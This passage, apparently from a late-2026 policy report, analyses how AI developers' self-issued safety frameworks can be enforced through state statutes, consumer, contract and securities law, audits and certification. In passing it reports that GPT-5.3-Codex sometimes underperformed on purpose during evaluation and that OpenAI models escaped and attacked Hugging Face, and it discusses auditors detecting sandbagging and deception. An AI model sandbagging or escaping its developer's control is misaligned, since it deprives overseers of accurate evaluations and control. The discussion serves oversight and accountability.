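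The objection therefore seems right about what these laws do to frameworks, and the defence holds only if legislators use what they learn. New York state senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the RAISE amendments, has proposed a bill that would answer the objection directly. It would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for frameworks that would prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), the bill went to committee in May 2026. If it passed, New York would judge the content of frameworks much as the Commission does.

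### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three state laws but has so far declined to. SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law pre-empts it. One proposal would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders opposing it, and the ban was dropped in July 2025, according to his office.

President Trump tried to limit state regulation by executive order in December 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. To displace one, the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling against the state law, and none of these appears to have displaced SB 53 by December 2026.

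In June 2026, Trump signed another order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Because the review is voluntary, it does not conflict with state duties and would not replace them. California can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois has a similar provision covering its whole Act, but the federal alternative must also require independent audits.

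## Enforcement through consumer, contract and securities law

If a start-up publishes a safety standard for a dosing assistant it sells to hospitals, neither SB 53 nor the laws modeled on it will hold the company to that standard. Older, more general consumer, contract and securities laws might. They don't require anyone to publish a standard, but they can create liability for false statements and broken promises, and a published standard usually contains many statements and promises.

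### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the three-part test used by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The company must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice. That conduct must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

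An AI company will almost certainly not face FTC action just for saying "we care about safety", because the statement contains no fact that an investigator could check. Lawyers call such statements puffery. They could still contribute to a misleading overall impression. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC can enforce AI companies' voluntary commitments because the agency judges the "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, including what a company implies. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a page about how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and some readers will take that to mean the company has met them.

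"We test every model before release" is a factual claim, and one untested model would make it false. A company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis, so it should have the test records before publishing. "Test" is vague, but under the FTC's 1983 deception policy, a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if either is false. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. That would have been a weak defence before the FTC, but only if ordinary customers had read the table containing the wording.

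A company that says it is "certified to standard X" implies that an independent body examined it. If the company wrote the standard and did the checking itself, the claim could mislead even though a certificate exists. The FTC already applies this reasoning to environmental marketing, where it considers a paint maker's self-awarded green seal deceptive if no independent certifier evaluated the paint. A certification claim could also be false if the certificate has expired or covers a different product.

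Materiality is harder to show for frontier AI frameworks than for advertisements. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty, but a programmer choosing a coding model may not care how it answers when pressured to lie, and xAI published the failing score itself. A hospital that relied on a promise to test for dosing errors could give much stronger evidence that the promise mattered to its decision.

#### What the FTC has done about such claims

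In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings while keeping keys that could have let it access them. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to set up a security programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose text. Workado also paid nothing, but it had to notify customers and may no longer advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

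These outcomes look mild because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. The order matters more, since it typically lasts 20 years and each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000. It also provides an enforcer, a sanction and sometimes a right to evidence, which the text of a self-issued standard cannot. But most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, as Kelley Drye acknowledges, so courts have seldom tested the limits of its legal theory.

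In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it trains a model to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. According to Stanford Law School, the theory is that customers expect truthful answers, so steering a model toward something else without telling them is a material misrepresentation. A broad reading could cover a developer that quietly trains its model to give poor answers about pathogens, which gives developers a reason to disclose such safeguards. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and the nonprofit Fight for the Future urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal because they oppose the government dictating what private speakers may say. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, the FTC also claims that Section 5 overrides any state law that requires an AI company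 to deceive its customers. That argument poses little threat to SB 53, because SB 53 requires disclosure.

EU consumer law deals with voluntary codes more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it says a code of conduct binds it and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code (not just an aspiration), as long as this is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The directive defines a code as rules for "traders", in the plural, so one company's private framework may fall outside that provision. The general ban on misleading claims would still apply.

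### The eight state suits against OpenAI

US states have their own consumer protection laws, often with civil penalties that the FTC lacks. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks.

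In their deception claim, the states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Such a restriction goes well beyond correcting an advertisement and is much harder to connect to anything OpenAI told consumers.

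OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court has ruled on the allegations, and eight separate courts could reach different conclusions.

The October suits focus on OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT, so they don't depend on what the Preparedness Framework requires. They could still cost OpenAI far more than a breach of SB 53 would. Newsroom America reports that the same consumer protection approach won $942 million from Meta. California's separate November lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

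### When a standard becomes part of a contract

A published standard binds a seller in contract only if it becomes part of the bargain. The clearest way to include it is to attach it to the contract. A hospital could write into its purchase contract: "The supplier shall comply with its AI Safety Standard, version 2.1, attached as Schedule 3." If the supplier then skips a test that version 2.1 requires, it has broken the contract even if nobody is hurt.

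A standard can also become part of a contract through marketing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about a product becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. Opinions and general praise don't count, so this rule would divide the three statements above in much the same way. US courts disagree about whether software that customers use over the internet counts as goods, so a cautious buyer will write the promise into the contract itself.

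Usually only the parties to a contract and anyone they meant to benefit can sue under it, so an injured patient's family would normally need a different kind of claim. Some states extend warranties on goods to other people the product injures.

Sellers have several ways to weaken the promise:

- An "entire agreement" clause limits the bargain to the signed documents, which can exclude a standard that appears only on the seller's website.
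- An "as is" clause removes the warranties that the law would otherwise imply. It can't easily cancel an express promise in the same contract, because courts try to give effect to the specific words.
- A liability cap leaves the promise in place but makes breaking it cheap. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year, loses $5 million and has agreed to a cap of one year's fees, it recovers $200,000.
- A right to change the terms lets the seller replace the standard during the contract.

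The last of these matters most for self-issued standards, because companies revise them often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. If a customer's contract refers to the policy "as updated from time to time", the customer is entitled only to what the current version promises. A contract that names version 3.4 keeps that text in force between the parties even if Anthropic later publishes a new one. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce changes that a seller makes without notice or applies to past events, but naming the version is safer for the buyer than relying on this.

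#### Government buyers

Public agencies can write a standard into a tender and reject bidders that don't accept it. The US federal government also has a stronger remedy than most private buyers. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

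In July 2025 the genetics company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems while falsely stating that the software met cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST. The government did not rely on a security breach, and the settlement included no finding of liability. An AI supplier that falsely claims to follow its own published standard could face a similar case if the claim was material to the government's decision to pay.

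A large buyer can also reject a developer's safety limits. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It also warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to demand extra contractual protections. Those protections could be firmer than the promises Anthropic publishes.

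### What a company tells investors

A false statement to investors can lead to liability if it is material. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its likelihood against the size of its potential effect. A small chance of a disaster that could ruin the company can therefore be material.

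Courts also dismiss securities claims based on puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim that the insurer Cigna had misled investors with its code of ethics and general statements about compliance. But a federal judge let shareholders proceed with their case against Massey Energy, which had repeatedly told investors about its safety record before an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. Massey had supported its safety claims with accident rates, which were specific enough for investors to compare with the facts.

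Most securities cases about AI so far concern exaggerated claims about the technology. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI abilities they could not substantiate, and they paid a combined $400,000 to settle. Fortune (2026) counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which alleged overstated capabilities. Keystone puts the 2025 total at about 16, or 8% of all federal securities class actions, and distinguishes a company calling itself "AI-driven" from one making specific claims about customers or revenue. By the same reasoning, "safety is our priority" would probably be puffery, while "no model ships until it passes our cyber test" could be a material misstatement.

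Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that a company takes on legal risk if its safety disclosures and its SEC filings describe the same risk differently. It could be liable under AI statutes such as SB 53, which bans false statements, and also under securities, fraud or consumer law.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that about 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages deal with risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether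 the prospectus is accurate, so the filing does not give the company's safety policy official recognition.

One risk concerned that policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Zinner describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A company-wide doubling of the pace of progress meets the threshold if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" that doubling. A single model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

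Anthropic changed its account of this risk twice in 15 days.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and none of its current models had exceeded the threshold |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice an acceleration in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

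Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the November 2 wording. The admission about the past mattered legally because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A federal appeals court allowed a case against Google's parent, Alphabet, to proceed on that ground in 2021. Anthropic's first version was open to that criticism, and the second removed the problem before anyone bought shares in the offering.

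The 10 November statement did not contradict the system card Anthropic had published the day before. The card said the company did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, while the filing dealt with the company's whole rate of progress. Outside evidence suggests the call was close. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's 5 November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had also calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's confidential August risk report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

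An investor would struggle to prove the statement false because it is a judgement about the future. The investor would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or misled investors about its stated basis by leaving out facts. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and some of its forecasts remain confidential. But it disclosed that it was relying on expectations. A court may find it more useful to ask whether Anthropic then does what it planned in its policy for that situation, such as recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats from staff and from AI systems.

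The law on public offerings favours investors more than ordinary fraud law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a buyer of the new shares can sue over a material error in the registration statement without proving that the company knew about it. The statutory protection for forecasts does not apply to a company's first public offering. An investor who paid $80 a share and sold at $60 could claim up to $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. The relevant text is the one in force when the registration took effect. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

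Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the duty to warn investors is what made this important fact about a self-issued standard public. That duty protects investors, though, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That criticism could matter legally if Anthropic later gave up a large amount of revenue for safety reasons, but the prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors could hardly claim they were not warned.

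Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, it must balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and judges defer heavily to directors. This status gives outsiders no right to hold Anthropic to its safety policy.

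### How the routes compare

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | The FTC or a state attorney general, and consumers under many state laws | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers; private claimants often need to show a loss | Orders to stop or change a practice, and under state law civil penalties or compensation |
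| Contract law | The parties and anyone they meant to benefit | The standard was a term, and the other side broke it | Damages up to any cap, or an end to the contract |
| Securities law, public offering | Buyers of the new shares | A material misstatement or omission in the registration statement | Compensation for the fall in the share price |
| Securities law, fraud | Investors or the SEC | A material falsehood made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and a resulting loss | Compensation, or SEC penalties and orders |

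Contract offers the most precise control, because a buyer can choose the version, the test and the penalty, but it mainly helps buyers with enough bargaining power to get those terms. Consumer law protects people who could never negotiate them, though it depends on an official deciding to act. Securities law can produce the largest claims, but investors may have nothing to recover if a dangerous breach never affects the share price.

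Consumer, contract and securities law are hard to enforce against a company that weakens its standard openly. Gallagher argues, mostly correctly, that current laws can't deal with Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. Anthropic announced the change, so it didn't deceive new customers about its future conduct, and investors in the November offering could read the revised policy before they bought. But a customer whose contract named version 2.2 could still insist on the old promise.

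## How an audit of an AI developer works

Contract, consumer and securities claims over a safety standard depend on evidence of what the company did, and the company usually holds that evidence. An audit lets someone else examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who show confidential material to outside assessors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Audits of frontier developers therefore vary widely, including in the question the auditor agrees to answer.

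### Three different questions

An auditor may be asked whether a company followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether the model is safe. Readers can easily mistake a finding that the company followed its framework for a finding that the framework is adequate and the model is safe.

Suppose Example AI promises in its framework to give each new model 100 written questions about dangerous viruses and to add special safeguards to any model that answers more than 90 correctly. Its latest model answers 82 correctly, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor finds the records, repeats the test, gets 82 again and reports that Example AI followed its framework.

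A virologist objects to the framework itself. If specialists average 60 on the same questions, a model could know far more than they do and still stay under the limit. The questions also don't test whether the model can give practical help, such as working out why an experiment failed. The virologist then gives the model to students with no laboratory training, who use it to complete a dangerous procedure they couldn't manage alone. Example AI has kept its promise, but its framework is inadequate and its model is unsafe.

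| Question | What the auditor compares | What the auditor needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | The company's conduct with its own text | Test records, logs and minutes of decisions |
| Is the framework adequate? | The text with the risks, the law and good practice elsewhere | Expertise in the risk |
| Is the model safe? | The model and its safeguards with the harm it could do | Access to the model and freedom to design tests |

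A developer can also break its own standard without making anyone less safe. That may be true of xAI, which broke its own limit when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

### From scope to findings

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, meaning the models, risks, period and parts of the company that the audit will cover. METR (2026) examined one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for one kind of ability, AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only for a single month and only for the risk of AI agents going rogue inside those companies.

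An audit with a narrow scope saves time but may miss the source of harm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally. OpenAI had not released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, so an audit of only its public products would have missed that model.

The next step is to set the criteria, which can come from the company's own policies, regulations or industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures, as the virologist did, because a company could choose an easy test.

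An auditor can discover only what its access allows. A thorough audit might require access to the model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, and governance records, as well as interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

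The auditor then gathers evidence and records the source of each piece. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such evidence can be wrong if the company is unaware of a problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. During those months, an employee could have told an auditor in good faith that the classifiers were working.

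Testing can catch that kind of mistake, since an auditor who sends the system dangerous requests will see whether anything blocks them. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, during which it ran a few tests of its own and could read the model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps an auditor detect when a model deliberately underperforms, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did, but ten days leaves little time to follow up a suspicious result.

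A finding compares the evidence with one of the criteria. "The monitoring software blocked 91 of 100 harmful actions, and the framework requires 95" is useful because the company can dispute it and a court can use it. "Monitoring could be stronger" is too vague to help either of them much.

### Corrections, redactions and expiry

Auditors make factual mistakes, so the company usually sees a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the company to have a structured chance to correct errors without undue influence over the conclusions. Anthropic has sometimes had more power than that. It could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, although METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR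 changed none of its conclusions. But a veto makes it hard to judge even the published reviews, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked others.

An auditor can reduce this doubt by publishing its drafts. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR then updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and published both versions with an appendix on the differences between them.

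The final report should set out the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence readers should place in them. The public may get a redacted version while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full text. Readers of the redacted version need to know whether anything important is missing. METR stated in its Frontier Risk Report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

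Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A twelve-month certificate would stay valid even if the company replaced the model in the second month, so a better certificate would expire as soon as the company changed the model or its monitoring software.

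### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | A baseline for frontier AI now |
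| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company is not carrying out a serious deception | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out a serious deception | Nothing that could conceal one | Research, with trials later |

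AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2 seems the right target for the leading companies, because the attack on Hugging Face involved failures in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its models. An auditor who only measured what one model could do might have missed those failures.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the model it tested is the one people use, that the logs are complete and that the company isn't training another model on undisclosed computers. The auditor can't rely on the company's assurances for any of this. Unlimited inspection might provide the evidence, but it would expose the secrets that make companies reluctant to admit auditors. Auditors need ways to verify these facts without seeing everything else, and enough staff to keep checking as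 the systems change.

After reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. The company rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure well. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people would not have enough time to make new models safe.

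On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review came out of a larger investigation, published that day under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and the assessment covered the pace of Anthropic's research in October.

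#### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

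METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for them. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

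METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

#### What METR concluded

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it doubted whether the company had applied its own policy correctly, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

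The two versions of Anthropic's report show why private access mattered. According to Brinsa, the public version described a large speed-up in research from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR based its figure of 1.97 on one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

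The difference is small, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. In the review of the August report, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

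Anthropic redacted much more of the companion assessment, including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. This evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can still examine METR's benchmark estimate, which put recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate (other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9), but they have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind its overall judgment.

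METR also published the review late, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. By then, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### The audit duty in Illinois

METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. Illinois will require outside audits under SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

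The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, which are the procedures meant to keep it compliant. If Example AI tested every model last year only because one careful employee remembered to, it would have complied, but its controls would be weak. A release system that blocks any untested model would be a much stronger control.

The auditor must state in the report whether the company "substantially complied" with the Act. If it did not, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. A record filed two days late probably wouldn't prevent a finding of substantial compliance, but releasing a model without a required assessment probably would. Many cases will fall between these, so the finding will often depend on the auditor's judgment.

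Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The company must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. A company that skips the audit faces the Act's usual penalties. The auditor can't impose fines, but the Attorney General could use a documented deviation as the starting point for a case.

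The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves under SB 315, so an auditor could find Example AI fully compliant despite its poor virus test. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors developed theirs over decades, but auditors of frontier AI have no comparable rules, so the first few audits may set the pattern for the rest.

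### California's proposal to station evaluators inside companies

An annual audit could leave an event like July's escape undetected for months. California's AB 1, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would put evaluators inside the companies. The bill would revise SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent safety auditors.

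According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also strengthen enforcement, treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, and lower the size threshold for models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ computing operations, the figure the EU uses. Other provisions cover emergency shutdowns and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. The California Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems, so the terms may change before any vote.

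Anthropic already has a voluntary version of this arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can also end the access, which a statute could prevent.

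An evaluator on site could notice a problem in time to act. With access to OpenAI's logs, an independent evaluator might have recognised the early signs of escape that, according to California's lawsuit, the company ignored or missed before the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may gradually adopt their assumptions. US bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners partly for this reason.

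### Confidentiality, cost and the shortage of auditors

Details of a safeguard could help attackers, but that is a stronger reason to keep evidence from the public than from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem when it hides the evidence for an important public conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. He may be right, and publishing them could then worsen the risk METR was investigating. A regulator could still read the full text in confidence. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report and whatever else the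 company knows.

The cost looks manageable for the companies that Illinois covers. METR's investigation took roughly half a year of one person's work, or about $250,000 if we assume a specialist costs $500,000 a year. An audit ten times as large would cost $2.5 million, or 0.5% of annual revenue for a company just above the state's $500 million threshold. Delay might cost more, if a company had to hold back a valuable model until the auditor finished. SB 315 requires an annual audit, which shouldn't by itself hold up each release. Start-ups could find the same audit much harder to afford, which is a good reason to keep the revenue threshold.

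The most serious practical objection to these audits is the shortage of auditors. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times and assessed other companies, but few organisations have comparable experience. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but someone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses may not know how to investigate a failure in its monitoring system. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

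Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from the extra demand, though there is a real shortage of auditors. Developers also compete with auditors for the same people; the job offer to METR's team member is one example. Cooling-off periods between jobs at developers and auditors would protect auditors' independence but shrink the supply of qualified people just as the Illinois duty takes effect.

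## Certification and the checking of certifiers

Most customers will never read an audit report on an AI developer. They are more likely to ask for a certificate, which reduces the auditor's findings to a pass that a purchasing department can keep on file. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and on whether anyone competent has examined the certifier.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

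ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, train its staff, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company must write a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it uses and explaining why it left out the others.

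ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company that wants one, say Example AI for its hiring software, applies to a private certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, sets the order of the steps in certification.

1. **Application.** Example AI states which products, offices and activities the certificate should cover. The certifier decides whether it has the right expertise and how many days the audit will take.
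2. **Stage 1.** The auditors read the documents and check that Example AI has started auditing itself. If it has never assessed how its software affects job applicants, they should notice at this point.
3. **Stage 2.** The auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. If Example AI requires a bias test before each release, the auditors might pick five releases and ask for the five test results.
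4. **Correction.** One missing test may count as a minor fault, for which a credible plan is enough. If the gap casts doubt on the whole system, Example AI must fix it and the certifier must verify the fix before issuing anything.
5. **Decision.** Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
6. **Surveillance.** The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system has stopped working.
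7. **Renewal.** Before the three years run out, the certifier reassesses the whole system.

A certificate issued this way is reasonable evidence that Example AI manages risk systematically in the parts of its business that the certificate covers, but it provides very little evidence about whether any given model is safe. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reviewing the company's poor virus test, with its limit of 90 correct answers out of 100, would want to see that Example AI had identified the risk, chosen a control, run the test and kept the results. The auditor would not need to give the model to students in a laboratory, and probably wouldn't ask a virologist whether 90 was too high.

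ISO and IEC wrote the standard's requirements for the management system, but each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the limits that the system enforces are still self-issued.

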